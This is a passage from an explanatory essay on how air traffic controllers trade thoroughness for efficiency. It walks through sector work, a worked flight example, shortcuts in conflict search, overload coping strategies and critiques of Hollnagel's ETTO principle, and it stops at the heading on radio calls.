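# How air traffic controllers trade thoroughness for efficiency in everyday work

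## What air traffic controllers do and what they have to check

Air traffic control keeps aircraft from colliding, in flight and on the ground at airports, while keeping them moving. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air Traffic Services* (2023) lists preventing collisions first among its objectives, followed by expediting and maintaining an orderly flow of traffic. Controllers pursue both aims by giving pilots instructions. An instruction is safe only if, for example, no other aircraft is in the way and the pilot heard the right number. Controllers have to check such things but do not have time to check all of them completely. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel calls the resulting compromise between checking and getting on with the work the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off. Air traffic control is a good place to study it because regulators have written down so much of what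 controllers should check.

### Who controls what

Controllers divide the work by phase of flight. Tower controllers handle the runways and the aircraft taking off and landing. Area controllers, also called en-route controllers, handle flights during the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent. *How Air Traffic Control Works* describes approach controllers as the link between tower and area controllers.

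Air traffic controllers do different jobs depending on where they work. *The Area Controller*, an article in SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety, describes tower and approach work as mostly sequencing, because aircraft have to use the same runway one at a time. An area controller can let several aircraft leave the area by the same point at different heights, and spends most of a shift looking for pairs that will come too close and keeping them apart. Each flight needs little talk, in the simplest case one call when it enters the area and one when it leaves, so an area controller can handle more aircraft at once than a tower controller.

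An area control centre usually handles too much traffic for one working position, so it splits its airspace into sectors, each with its own radio frequency and normally its own team of two. The executive controller talks to the pilots, issues the instructions and keeps the aircraft apart. The planner controller agrees with neighbouring sectors, mostly by telephone, how each flight will enter and leave, and looks ahead for problems. Unlike a captain and co-pilot, the two controllers have equal authority unless local procedures state otherwise, according to SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller*. Sometimes one person does both jobs. *A new multi-sector planner position improves task sharing*, published by SESAR JU, the European partnership for modernising air traffic management, describes a planner who works with up to two executives.

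Controllers need a record of each flight because they can't keep all this traffic in their heads. Traditionally they use a flight strip, a narrow piece of paper showing the flight's callsign, route and level, and write each new instruction on it. Many centres now show the same data electronically, in a list or in a label beside the aircraft's symbol on the screen. Controllers also use these records, on paper or on screen, to see what they still have to do.

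Separation is the minimum distance, height or time that must remain between two aircraft. En route, the usual minima are 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and either one is enough. A conflict is a predicted breach of those minima, according to the international definition reproduced in SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection*. Cruising heights are given as flight levels, in hundreds of feet on a standard pressure setting, so FL 340 is roughly 34,000 feet.

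### One flight through a sector

SKYbrary gives the example of an invented flight, IVB995, whose crew wants to climb from FL 320 to cruise at FL 400. The flight will cross the sector and leave it at a point called FIREX. The controllers also have to consider ABC123, which is already cruising at FL 400 and will leave at FIREX too, and DJK0905, which will cross the path of IVB995 at FL 360. They have something to check at seven stages.

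1. Acceptance. Before the flight arrives, the planner receives an estimate, the advance notice of its entry into the sector, and has to establish that it can both come in and go out on the terms proposed. It cannot leave at FL 400, because ABC123 has that level. The planner sets the exit level to FL 380.

2. Conflict search. The planner then looks for trouble inside the sector. For an aircraft in level flight this means finding others at the same level. A climbing aircraft raises more questions, which SKYbrary lists: whether its present level causes a conflict, whether its final level does, whether any level in between does, and whether it will reach the planned level before the exit at all. Here the trouble lies in between, with DJK0905 at FL 360. The planner advises the executive to stop the first climb at FL 340.

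3. Clearance. A clearance is a controller's permission for an aircraft or vehicle to proceed under stated conditions. When the pilot calls, the executive identifies the aircraft, asks the crew to confirm the level they want, and clears them to FL 340. A few minutes later the executive notices that IVB995 is climbing fast enough to go on to FL 380. The two controllers discuss it, the executive asks the pilot whether the aircraft can keep up that rate, and only after a yes does the new clearance go out. A search that was good enough for FL 340 was not good enough for FL 380, so the controllers had to look again.

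4. Readback. The pilot repeats the instruction and the controller compares the repetition with what the instruction was. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the duty one line in the FAA's *Radio and Interphone Communications*: "Ensure that items read back are correct." The international rule in SKYbrary's *Read-back or Hear-back* adds that the controller must correct any discrepancy immediately.

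5. Monitoring. The executive has to see that the aircraft does what the pilot agreed to do. This is partly a feat of memory. The National Research Council's *Cognitive Task Analysis of Air Traffic Control* (1997), a study of the mental steps in the job, points out that a controller must remember, some minutes after sending an aircraft to a new level, to look back and confirm that it got there. Meanwhile every other aircraft needs looking at too. A controller scanning the screen usually gives each one a second or two, SKYbrary reports, and tries to leave none unattended for more than a minute. At two seconds each, thirty aircraft fill the minute, before anyone calls on the radio or the telephone rings.

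6. Coordination. The executive sees that the paths of IVB995 and DJK0905 diverge after FIREX, and that a direct route would let IVB995 reach its requested level sooner. That route affects the next sector, so the planner telephones to ask for it and gets an approval. The executive still waits until IVB995 has climbed above DJK0905 before issuing the direct route, and waits again for safe separation from ABC123 before clearing the flight to FL 400.

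7. Transfer. The executive tells the pilot to change to the next sector's frequency. Responsibility for the flight normally passes a few minutes later, which SKYbrary's *Transfer of Communication* calls potentially dangerous: for those minutes one controller answers for an aircraft that only another can talk to. While the pilot is changing frequency, neither can. The executive therefore has to be sure beforehand that the flight is clear of any potential conflict, and the next controller must not change its path before it crosses the boundary without coordinating the change or obtaining a release.

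These checks overlap, and controllers work through them for many flights at once, at different stages. Computer tools help with several of the checks. Some predict conflicts minutes ahead or test a clearance before the controller issues it. Safety nets, which are automatic warnings such as the short-term conflict alert, are meant to catch what people have missed.

Controllers also have checks to make during position relief, when one controller hands over a working position to the next, normally after an hour or two of continuous work. The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) set out four steps. First, the relieving controller previews the position by reading the status displays, listening to the radio and matching the traffic to the flight data. The outgoing controller then briefs aloud on the traffic and anything unusual, and answers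 questions. Next, the relieving controller takes over with an explicit statement or signal. Finally, the outgoing controller stays to review the position and report anything omitted. Both controllers are equally responsible for the briefing, so the relieving controller also has to be satisfied with it.

A controller who takes over halfway through IVB995's climb inherits a plan without having done the search for conflicts behind it. According to SKYbrary, relieving controllers normally expect their predecessor to have solved every conflict, or at least detected it and planned a solution. If the predecessor hasn't, the new controller may attend to problems further ahead and miss a near one.

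### Full checks, shortcuts and slips

A full check means verifying every condition that must hold before an action, as the procedure or good practice requires. An example of conflict search from SKYbrary shows how much work this can take. Two aircraft are heading for the same crossing point. The first is 100 nautical miles away at 400 knots and will be there in 15 minutes. If the second flew at the same speed, it would then be 20 miles behind. But it is 60 knots faster, so it gains a mile a minute, or 15 miles, which reduces the gap at the crossing to 5 miles, exactly the minimum. The faster aircraft keeps gaining after the first passes the crossing, so the distance between them falls below 5 miles and the controller has to act.

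A controller who works out how far apart two aircraft will be at their closest point has fully checked that pair. Another controller might see that one aircraft is 20 miles further from the crossing point than the other, know that such a gap is nearly always enough, and move on. This is a shortcut, which people use in place of a full check because it is quicker and normally gives the same answer. If both aircraft were flying at the same speed, the shortcut and the full check would normally agree.

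Fifteen aircraft make 105 pairs, and nobody expects a controller to measure them all. In one stage of the search that SKYbrary describes, the controller discards pairs that clearly cannot conflict, such as those whose paths never cross. A glance is enough to check those pairs. It is a shortcut when good practice is to measure a pair and the controller only glances at it.

A controller may trade thoroughness for efficiency knowingly, on a busy afternoon, or out of long habit, without feeling that it is a choice. According to the National Research Council, controllers ordinarily hold in long-term memory both formal procedures and informal strategies, which they pick up from experience and from watching colleagues. Some of these strategies are shortcuts, but others are ways of remembering callsigns or deciding what to do first.

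A slip is different because it is unintended. The controller meant to make the check, or believed they had made it, but it went wrong. SKYbrary's *Blind Spots* describes one kind, in which a controller fails to detect a conflict in the middle of their field of view, typically with the closest aircraft, which no one skips on purpose.

If a pilot reads back the wrong level and the controller lets it pass, it can be hard to tell whether the controller listened but misheard, or had stopped listening closely because readbacks are nearly always right. The recording sounds the same either way. The difference lies in how the controller usually works, and a recording of one call is poor evidence of that. A habit of half-listening also probably makes mishearing more likely, since the National Research Council stresses that controllers readily perceive what they expect and are vulnerable to missing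 what they don't.

Some omissions are neither, because no one required the check. After a transfer, the receiving sector normally does not report that the pilot has made contact, according to SKYbrary; it calls back only if the aircraft fails to appear on the frequency. A transferring controller who hears nothing and turns to other traffic has therefore not skipped a step. The people who designed the procedure chose to treat silence as a sign that all is well, and the controller is following that procedure.

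It is not always clear whether a check is required. Executives and planners try to watch each other's work and often catch each other's errors. According to SKYbrary, this monitoring is not part of their duties and cannot formally be. But the Civil Aviation Authority tells UK controllers who work together that they "should whenever possible" pay attention to each other's actions. Outside certain regulatory uses, it defines "should" as strongly advisable, so a controller needs a good reason for not doing it. A planner who never glances at the executive's clearances has therefore arguably taken a shortcut under the UK guidance, even though SKYbrary doesn't count this monitoring as a duty.

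### Why the procedures cannot cover everything

Safety specialists distinguish between work-as-imagined, the job as procedures describe it, and work-as-done, the job as people carry it out. Jean-Marc Flon, an operations manager at Paris Charles de Gaulle, uses these terms in the foreword to *Systems Thinking for Safety*, a white paper from the European air navigation organisation EUROCONTROL. He places work-as-imagined in formal rules, regulations and safety management systems, and work-as-done in the operational world, and calls it essential to explore the gaps between them. A gap can exist without anyone breaking a rule, often because the rule does not fully cover the situation.

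In its white paper, EUROCONTROL concludes that it is difficult or impossible to prescribe in detail what should be done in air traffic control. It contrasts an organisation with an aircraft engine. An engine has many parts, but a specialist can analyse them and predict what the engine will do. In air traffic control, the parts include people, who respond to one another and to changing conditions, and a small change can have a disproportionately large effect.

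Procedures can include warnings about individual hazards in a sector, but they cannot list every combination in advance. SKYbrary points out that a strong wind can make a small Boeing 737 faster over the ground than an Airbus A380, which can put two aircraft that look safely spaced into conflict. Aircraft avoiding storms are less predictable than others, and the controller has more to update each time one changes path. Where airlines can plan their own routes instead of following fixed airways, conflicts can arise anywhere, so controllers cannot rely on familiar crossing points to know where to look.

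The rules leave some decisions to the controller. The UK Civil Aviation Authority states that nothing in its manual prevents controllers from using their own discretion and initiative in unusual circumstances that the procedures may not cover. The FAA's *Introduction* to its air traffic control order requires controllers to use their best judgment in such circumstances. The UK manual also allows controllers to depart from basic procedures to speed up traffic, but only when they are "quite sure" that the extra coordination will not cause excessive workload or harm safety. Controllers have to decide for themselves how sure they need to be, usually while other aircraft are waiting.

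SKYbrary reports no strict rule on how often or for how long a controller must look at each aircraft. Controllers try to keep to the one-minute limit, but as a goal. What counts as a full check in monitoring therefore depends on good practice, and learning what that is requires asking controllers.

In *Towards understanding work-as-done in air traffic management safety assessment and design*, Woltjer, Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues (2015) present a method that uses workshops to describe everyday work as it is now and as it might be after a new technology or way of working is introduced. The descriptions are meant to help assess whether the change is safe. They tried the method on a concept for giving aircraft a controlled time of arrival. Their initial evaluation suggested that the method brought safety discussions closer to operational practice, but they were evaluating their own method and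 had only one test case.

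## Hollnagel's argument that shortcuts are normal and necessary

Hollnagel (2009) first set out the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off, or ETTO, at book length in *The ETTO Principle*, which he wrote for people who investigate accidents and assess risks. He objected that they study failures closely and neglect ordinary, successful work. He proposed that people constantly adjust what they do to the conditions, usually by giving up some thoroughness to gain efficiency. He has since put the case to air traffic controllers in talks and articles. He argues that these adjustments are normal, because everyone makes them, and necessary, because the work could not get done without them.

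Hounsgaard, who works with Hollnagel and has applied the principle in Danish health care, defines thoroughness and efficiency in *Understanding and using the ETTO principle* (2018). People are thorough if they act only when confident that the necessary and sufficient conditions are in place for the action to achieve its aim without unwanted effects. They are efficient if they use just enough resources for the result to be acceptable. These resources include time, money, materials, staff, and mental and physical effort.

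### Why controllers cannot be thorough about everything

In a 2013 talk for air traffic management, also called *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel compared the time and resources a task needs with those available. A controller's tasks need a lot of both. Hollnagel (2023) writes in *Human factors in control* that a controller has around 70 to 100 restrictions to consider across different sectors and positions, though not all at the same time.

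Suppose a controller has 60 seconds to give a descending aircraft an instruction. Speaking and hearing the readback take 10 seconds, which leaves 50 to check five other aircraft that might be in the way. Checking each one properly takes 15 seconds, or 75 in all, so the controller can either check three properly and ignore two, or spend 10 seconds on each of the five.

A controller who checks all five properly will speak too late. While checking, Hollnagel warns, they may also neglect other actions that are due and miss new events. If they speak at once instead, they may overlook a condition that had to hold, and they tend to look for the result they expect. The controller cannot calculate the best compromise either, because the calculation would use up some of the 50 seconds. Hollnagel concludes that the adjustment is always approximate, for the same reasons that make it necessary.

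This is a good argument about shortcuts in heavy traffic. At three in the morning, with two aircraft in the sector, the same controller has time to check everything and may still only glance. Hollnagel's definition covers that case because it includes saving effort as well as time. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, in a review of his book, describes a general preference for efficiency as human nature. But a controller saving effort on a quiet night could have done the full check, so that shortcut may be normal but isn't necessary in the way the busy controller's is.

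Hollnagel also points to the work-to-rule, a form of industrial action in which staff follow every rule exactly. He writes that if everyone tried to be thorough, productivity would suffer badly and safety would not necessarily improve. He thinks it equally unwise to let everyone put efficiency first. A work-to-rule is a rough test of thoroughness, since the staff are trying to slow things down, but it suggests that following all the written rules takes more work than people normally fit into a shift.

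### Why success and failure may have the same source

Accident investigators have often assumed that work goes well when people follow the procedure and badly when someone makes an error. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* calls this way of thinking Safety-I, in which safety means that as few things as possible go wrong. Under the alternative, Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right. People make things go right by adjusting their work to the conditions, but the same adjustments occasionally end badly. Hollnagel held this view before the book appeared. Vinson's blog post *Failures and ETTO* (2006) reports Hollnagel's conclusion that no specific component explains either normal performance or failures.

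In the 2013 talk, Hollnagel discussed an accident from a 1931 textbook. A circular-saw operator lost his thumb because he pushed a board past the blade with his fingers instead of the push stick provided. He had worked that way about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times, and had never been hurt. Hollnagel divides the proper method into seven steps, three of which consist only of handling the stick. An investigator looking for what the operator did differently on the day of the accident might find nothing. However, someone had foreseen the injury and provided the stick to prevent it.

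Hollnagel adds that making such a trade-off is "never wrong in itself". He objects that others expect people to be efficient and thorough at once, or rather to have been thorough whenever hindsight shows that efficiency was a mistake. Similarly, according to a comment in EUROCONTROL's *Principle 7. Trade-offs*, no compromise satisfies all of a controller's goals, and after a bad outcome it is too easy to look at only one side of the compromise. This is a fair warning against judging people by results, but "never wrong" is too strong as a general claim. Hollnagel himself holds that an activity cannot be expected to succeed without a minimum of thoroughness, and people can sometimes tell beforehand that they are below that minimum.

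A shortcut can also be both ordinary and dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that controllers hand over a position 10,000 times and skip part of the briefing in 4,000 of those handovers. Ten handovers lead to trouble, eight of them after a shortened briefing. The shortcut works 3,992 times out of 4,000, so it is part of normal work. But trouble follows one in 500 shortened briefings and only one in 3,000 full ones. So knowing that a shortcut comes before both successes and failures isn't enough to decide whether controllers should keep taking it.

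According to the publisher's summary of Hollnagel's book, bad outcomes come from the same processes that produce successes rather than from errors and malfunctions. EUROCONTROL is more cautious and accepts that failures and malfunctions explain some bad outcomes. The cautious version fits air traffic control better, because a controller who listens carefully to a readback can still mishear it, and the idea of a trade-off doesn't help explain that slip.

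### The reasons people give for not checking

Hollnagel collected the stock justifications people give, to themselves or to others, when they decide not to check further. He calls them ETTO rules, although nobody has to obey them. Hounsgaard lists seventeen that concern work, which fall roughly into four groups.

| Kind of reason | ETTO rules | A controller's example |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement about the case | "It looks fine"; "It is not really important"; "It is normally OK, there is no need to check"; "It is good enough for now"; "It looks like a Y, so it probably is a Y" | A planner sees a familiar airline and destination and accepts the flight without reading its whole route. |
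| Trust in other people's checks | "It will be checked later by someone else"; "It has been checked earlier by someone else"; "I am not an expert on this, so I will let you decide"; "If you don't say anything, I won't either" | A controller taking over a position assumes that the last one compared a climbing aircraft with the traffic above it. |
| Habit | "We always do it in this way here"; "It normally works"; "I cannot remember how to do it" | An executive clears the morning flight from a nearby airport to its usual level without looking for other traffic there. |
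| Production pressure | "Doing it this way is much quicker"; "There is no time (or resources) to do it now"; "We must not use too much of X"; "We must get this done"; "It must be ready in time" | An outgoing controller leaves the weather out of the briefing because three pilots are calling. |

The groups overlap. For instance, Frankfurt approach controllers who shorten their radio phrases, one of Hollnagel's examples, act from both habit and production pressure. Some rules also fit their group loosely. Two people who agree to say nothing don't necessarily trust each other's checks, since both may know that a check is missing.

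Some of these reasons give a controller more information about safety than others. "It looks fine" is based on a look, however brief, and "it normally works" is based on past cases, so either can be right or wrong about the traffic. "It must be ready in time" explains why someone dropped the check but has no bearing on whether the aircraft are safely apart.

### What a controller does as traffic builds up

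ETTO rules mostly concern one check at a time, but a controller may also face more information than they can take in. Hollnagel (2019), in *Invisible Trade-offs and Visible Consequences*, describes seven ways people cope with this overload, based on a 1960 article by J. G. Miller in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*. Overload begins when more information comes in than the person can handle at that moment, whether because the input has grown, the person is tired, or both.

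An executive controller might have eight aircraft in the sector while storms to the north push more flights in and pilots keep asking to turn around the clouds. At twelve aircraft, the controller still looks at every one, but less closely, which Hollnagel calls reduced precision. For example, the controller reads an aircraft's level but doesn't take in how fast it is climbing.

If that isn't enough, the controller starts filtering, which means attending to some kinds of information and ignoring others. They watch the aircraft that are climbing, descending or avoiding storms, and ignore those in level cruise because these normally cause no trouble. This leaves fewer aircraft to watch, but the controller may miss a cruising aircraft that turns to avoid a cloud.

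The next step is to use fewer categories. With eight aircraft, the controller watched a pair that would pass 6 miles apart and ignored a pair that would pass 30 miles apart. Now the controller classes every pair as either a conflict or not. The 6-mile pair is still legally separated, so the controller treats it like the 30-mile pair and stops watching it.

Then the controller begins queuing requests. They tell pilots who ask for a direct route to "stand by", hoping to have time for them later. Hollnagel calls this the triumph of hope over experience, a phrase he borrows from Samuel Johnson. He adds that when people return to the queue, they will probably have to filter it. Once the controller realises that they will never have time, they drop the requests, which is omission.

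Decentralisation means bringing in more people or tools. The planner might take over some of the coordination, or a supervisor might open another position and split the sector. Unlike glancing or queuing, this adds capacity and need not make anyone less thorough. But the new controller needs a briefing, and a controller who is already ignoring requests has little time to give one, so it would be easier to ask for help at twelve aircraft than at twenty.

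The last resort is escape, which for Hollnagel includes leaving the scene and denying that the conflict exists. Controllers can hardly leave while handling twenty aircraft, so denial seems more likely. A controller might tell the supervisor that everything is fine, or work on one difficult pair of aircraft as though the others were not there.

Hollnagel presents the strategies as a progression from mild to drastic, but gives no data on whether people go through them in that order. He also treats incoming traffic as fixed, although a controller can sometimes ask a neighbouring sector to hold flights back.

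These strategies can leave the controller with too little information instead of too much. A controller who has ignored the cruising aircraft for some minutes has to guess what those aircraft are doing. Hollnagel names three common ways controllers guess: they extrapolate from what they last knew, assume that the usual thing is happening, or match the situation to one that looks similar.

### When quick recognition is expertise and when it is a skipped check

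In the 1950s Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, had already argued that people lack the time and mental capacity to compare every option, so they take one that meets their standard, which he called satisficing. The planner who gave IVB995 an exit level of FL 380 could have satisficed by taking an acceptable free level without asking whether another level or route would save more fuel. The planner could still have checked carefully that FL 380 was free. Satisficing concerns how long to look for a better option, while Hollnagel's principle also covers how sure to be that the chosen one is safe.

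The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders in the 1980s and found that they seldom compared options. They recognised what kind of fire it was, thought of the usual response, and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. Klein calls these recognition-primed decisions. He endorsed Hollnagel's book and called the principle "simple but profound", but he stresses the knowledge that makes an expert fast, while Hollnagel draws attention to what a fast worker may have given up. The editorial in HindSight (2019), EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, combines the two ideas by treating expertise as the ability to make effective trade-offs.

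A controller can take in the fact that decides a case, or miss it, in the same brief glance. In the earlier crossing example, one controller recognises that a fast aircraft is catching up with a slow one and sees the conflict without any arithmetic. Another sees only the 20-mile gap and moves on. An observer could not tell the difference, since both controllers looked at the screen for a second or two. Asking each of them what would have made them look again would help.

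In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement, agreed on two conditions for trusting expert intuition. The surroundings must be regular enough for the signs a person relies on to be reliable, and the person must have learned those signs through practice and feedback. On an ordinary day, with familiar routes and aircraft types, a controller's surroundings probably meet the first condition quite well. Storms and strong winds make the signs less reliable. Feedback is also patchy, because a controller who misses a harmless mistake may never find out.

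Expertise cannot replace every check. Even the most experienced controller can't tell from the screen alone whether a pilot has just heard the right level, so they have to listen to the readback.

### Whether anything could count against the principle

An investigator who knows the outcome can explain any act as a trade-off, so the explanation is of little use. If a controller skipped a check and two aircraft came too close, the investigator can say the controller was too efficient. If the controller checked everything and spoke too late, the investigator can say they were too thorough, and if nothing happened, that they struck the right balance.

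Hollnagel's wording leaves his argument open to the objection that it is hard to disprove. In his book, he defines the trade-off as something people make "frequently – or always". A single counterexample would refute "always", but testing "frequently" would require counting how often people make the trade-off. Elsewhere he suggests that any living system with some awareness of its own existence will show the trade-off "in one way or the other", which leaves almost nothing that could be a counterexample. EUROCONTROL warns that investigators often reconstruct the causes of an accident rather than find them, and the same warning applies when an investigator finds a trade-off.

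Hounsgaard's examples show how loosely the rules can fit. A family doctor read only the headings of scan results, and Hounsgaard matched this with four rules, including "it has been checked earlier by someone else". The doctor's own reasons were that he had always done it this way, that it normally worked, and that it saved time for other patients. He didn't mention anyone else's check. Hospital staff put only the main finding in the heading. Hounsgaard matched this with "we always do it in this way here", but the staff said it was the agreed procedure. Doctors who were supposed to sort patients into "urgent" and "normal" had invented extra grades such as "urgent +". She matched this with "it normally works", although the doctors were making finer distinctions than the procedure asked for. If the rules fit cutting a corner, following a procedure and taking extra care, an investigator cannot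 use them to tell which one happened. To her credit, Hounsgaard sets the workers' own reasons beside the rules, so readers can see the mismatches.

Other theories of accidents have the same difficulty. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that complex, tightly connected systems are prone to accidents, but *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a system that has gone without such an accident could still have one in future.

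In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2022) attacks Safety-II and related approaches more broadly, without discussing the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off by name. Cooper calls their main tenets untested propositions and says that their advocates have not explained how to prove them. Cooper considers it a truism that people succeed far more often than they are involved in failure. Comparing work-as-imagined with work-as-done is also not new, since specialists in task analysis have long done so. Cooper also cites a review of 472 publications on resilience engineering, the research field behind Safety-II. The review reported none that demonstrated an effect on safety performance.

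The missing evidence on safety performance is a serious problem for anyone selling a Safety-II programme, but it matters less for Hollnagel's account of how people work, which could be true even if no such programme had ever prevented an accident. The charge that his principle is a truism is more damaging. If the principle means only that people have limited time and usually succeed, it needs no testing and people learn little from it. Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, adds that Hollnagel's picture of Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. If she is right, his view differs less from earlier safety work than it seems to.

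Hollnagel's defenders could concede that the general principle is close to arithmetic, like a household budget. No one tests whether people can spend the same money twice, but the budget still helps predict what they will cut when the rent rises. The principle should be judged by whether it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong, and several of its predictions could.

If Hollnagel is right, controllers who get busier will check less or let other work wait. Researchers could test this by agreeing in advance on what a full position-relief briefing contains, then counting the items covered in light and heavy traffic and measuring any delay to other work. If controllers covered everything just as carefully in heavy traffic and nothing else suffered, there would have been no trade-off over that range of traffic. Researchers would have to measure both the briefings and the other work, because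 otherwise a defender of the argument could always say that something they hadn't measured had suffered.

EUROCONTROL also claims that trying to achieve safety by constraining how people vary their work is counterproductive, because it will inevitably make it harder for them to get the results they want. Cooper offers evidence against this from deep-sea fishing, where vessel masters decide alone whether to keep fishing in worsening conditions. Cooper reports that fatal incident rates halve when formal safety structures are in place. If the aim is fewer deaths, that is hard to reconcile with EUROCONTROL's claim. But it doesn't rule out a loss of production, because it doesn't show whether the boats caught less fish.

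Hollnagel also predicts that trade-offs play a larger part in management than in front-line work, because managers have less information and less clearly defined tasks. This would be harder to test, because few managers have anything like a readback, where an observer can tell whether the check took place.

Hollnagel's most important claim to test is that success and failure have the same source. EUROCONTROL calls it a "safe bet" that, major disasters aside, something that goes wrong will have gone right many times before. Observers could record what controllers do on ordinary shifts, before anyone knows the outcome, and investigators could look for the same acts before incidents. If the acts that preceded incidents were also common on ordinary shifts, that would support Hollnagel. If they were very rare on ordinary shifts, he would be wrong about those incidents, and investigators would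 have good reason to go back to looking for errors.

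## Shortcuts in conflict search, radio calls and runway scans

Controllers make many of their checks alone, such as comparing aircraft to find conflicts, listening to what pilots read back, and looking at the runway before letting anyone use it. The danger of taking a shortcut depends a good deal on how soon the controller finds out that it has failed. A missed conflict may be visible on the screen for several minutes, but a controller who is wrong about the runway in thick fog may see nothing that reveals the mistake.

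### Choosing which pairs to measure

A sector with 12 aircraft has 66 pairs that could conflict (12 × 11 ÷ 2). If a controller needed 15 seconds to measure each pair properly, measuring them all would take sixteen and a half minutes, and several of the aircraft would have left the sector by then.

Controllers seldom have to check all 66 pairs. Aircraft arrive one by one, so a controller who has already compared the first 11 with each other only has to compare the twelfth with those 11, which takes 2 minutes 45 seconds. Likewise, if a new clearance changes one aircraft's level, the controller has to recheck that aircraft's 11 pairs but not the other 55. Only a controller who has just taken over the position and doesn't trust the predecessor's search would have to check all 66.

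The controller doesn't need to measure most of the 11 new pairs either. For example, the twelfth aircraft might enter at FL 350 and cross the sector at that level. The other 11 might be as follows.

| Other aircraft | Number | Reason not to measure the pair | What would undo that reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising at other levels, at least 1,000 feet away | 6 | Their levels keep them apart | Either aircraft changes level |
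| On paths that stay at least 20 miles from the new one | 2 | Their paths keep them apart | Either aircraft turns |
| Descending from FL 390 to FL 310 across the new aircraft's path | 1 | None | |
| At FL 350 on the same route, catching up from behind | 1 | None | |
| A daily flight at FL 350 on a crossing path | 1 | "This pair never conflicts" | A late departure, a strong wind or an unusual speed |

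The controller can safely discard the first eight. Two aircraft at FL 350 and FL 370 cannot lose separation while both keep their levels, whatever their speed or delay, so a glance is enough to check them. A pilot may still leave the level by mistake, but a more careful check beforehand wouldn't reveal that. The controller also usually knows when to recheck a pair, because aircraft normally change level or route only after a new clearance.

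The daily flight usually passes the crossing point four minutes ahead of the new aircraft. At 480 knots each aircraft covers 8 miles a minute, so the new one is still 32 miles away. The controller has seen this many times and doesn't look. Today the daily flight left late and is only 45 seconds ahead, so the new aircraft will be just 6 miles from the crossing point when the daily flight gets there.

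Six miles is more than the five-mile minimum, so even a controller who took a quick look might be satisfied. But the distance keeps shrinking at first, because the new aircraft is still approaching the crossing point and the other has only begun to move away from it. If the paths cross at right angles, the two are closest about 22 seconds later, at 6 ÷ √2, or 4.2 miles. Nobody has issued a clearance that would prompt the controller to look again, and the controller would have to read the flight data to notice the late departure.

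If discarding a pair takes the controller 2 seconds and measuring it takes 15, discarding the eight safe pairs saves 104 seconds. Discarding the daily flight as well saves another 13. This last shortcut provides about a ninth of the saving and adds nearly all of the risk. The times are invented, but the pattern should hold wherever most aircraft cruise at steady levels. In a sector full of climbing and descending aircraft, controllers can rule out fewer pairs by level and are more tempted to rely on habit.

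A controller who misses the conflict may still notice it on a later scan, while the two aircraft are some distance apart. Having noticed it late, the controller then has to instruct a pilot to turn abruptly or make an unplanned climb. Each day the pair doesn't conflict, the controller becomes a little more confident that it never does.

### How earlier traffic affects the search

A controller who says that a pair of aircraft never conflicts is relying on memory. Memory can also affect people whose only task is to look for conflicts. Loft, Humphreys and Neal (2004) studied this in three experiments, reported in *The Influence of Memory for Prior Instances on Performance in a Conflict Detection Task*. They first showed participants pairs of aircraft that repeatedly conflicted or repeatedly passed safely. They then tested the participants on new pairs that resembled the earlier ones to varying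 degrees.

Participants found a conflict faster when the pair of aircraft resembled one that had repeatedly conflicted. When the pair resembled one that had repeatedly passed safely, they took longer to find the conflict and sometimes missed it. Recalling the earlier outcome and stopping the search would explain the missed conflicts but not the delays. It seems more likely that participants kept looking and that their memory of safe passes interfered with their judgment of what they saw.

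If so, the line between a shortcut and a slip is less clear than it seems. One controller may take a shortcut by deciding not to measure the daily flight, while another may try to assess it and still see the usual safe crossing. Telling the second controller to be more thorough might not help much, since they already believe they are checking.

Experiments that show people isolated pairs of aircraft are easier to control but leave out part of the job. Loft, Hill and colleagues built a simulator for research on these questions, ATC-lab, which has two versions. The simpler version shows isolated pairs, so the experimenter controls what the participant attends to. The other shows a simplified en-route sector, in which participants have to search the screen for conflicts and resolve them. With 12 aircraft on the screen, a controller can miss a conflict by never looking at the two aircraft together.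 If memory also guides where controllers look, experiments with isolated pairs may understate the effect of memory.

Controllers' memories may also mislead them in a way the experiments did not set out to test. Two flights may never conflict because a controller in the neighbouring sector slows one of them every morning before handing it over. The receiving controller remembers only that the two always pass safely. When someone new works in the neighbouring sector and doesn't slow the aircraft, the receiving controller has no reason to expect a conflict.

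Even a careful measurement gives only a prediction. Loft, Bolland and colleagues (2007), in *Modelling the Human Air Traffic Controller, Part 1*, point out that flight conditions make an aircraft's future path inherently uncertain. If the controller's estimate of the speed difference between two aircraft could be wrong by 10 knots, the predicted gap between them could be wrong by 2.5 miles after 15 minutes. A predicted gap of 6 miles could then turn out to be anything from 3.5 to 8.5. Five minutes before the crossing, the possible error is only 0.8 miles, so the controller can be fairly confident that the gap will exceed 5.

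Controllers therefore have to weigh when to decide as well as how much effort to spend. If they decide early, they must either accept weak evidence or move an aircraft that might have been fine. Waiting gives them better evidence but leaves fewer solutions, and they have to remember to return to the problem.

In many kinds of laboratory tasks, people make more mistakes when told to be fast than when told to be accurate. Psychologists often explain this by supposing that people collect evidence until they have enough to decide, and that they settle for less when rushed. But a rushed controller who fears a missed conflict far more than a needless instruction may err on the side of caution and turn more aircraft. The extra turns take up radio time and leave the controller with changed flight paths to check again.

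A controller who postpones a task may forget it. Michael Wilson and colleagues studied how interruptions affect memory for postponed tasks, using undergraduates with limited training who ran a simulated sector. In PsyPost's *Study shows how interruptions could screw up the prospective memory*, Wilson cautions that expert controllers would forget far less often than the students did, and says he would like to validate the findings with real controllers. The experiment is better evidence that interruptions can matter than of how much they matter in a control centre.

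### Saving a second on each radio call

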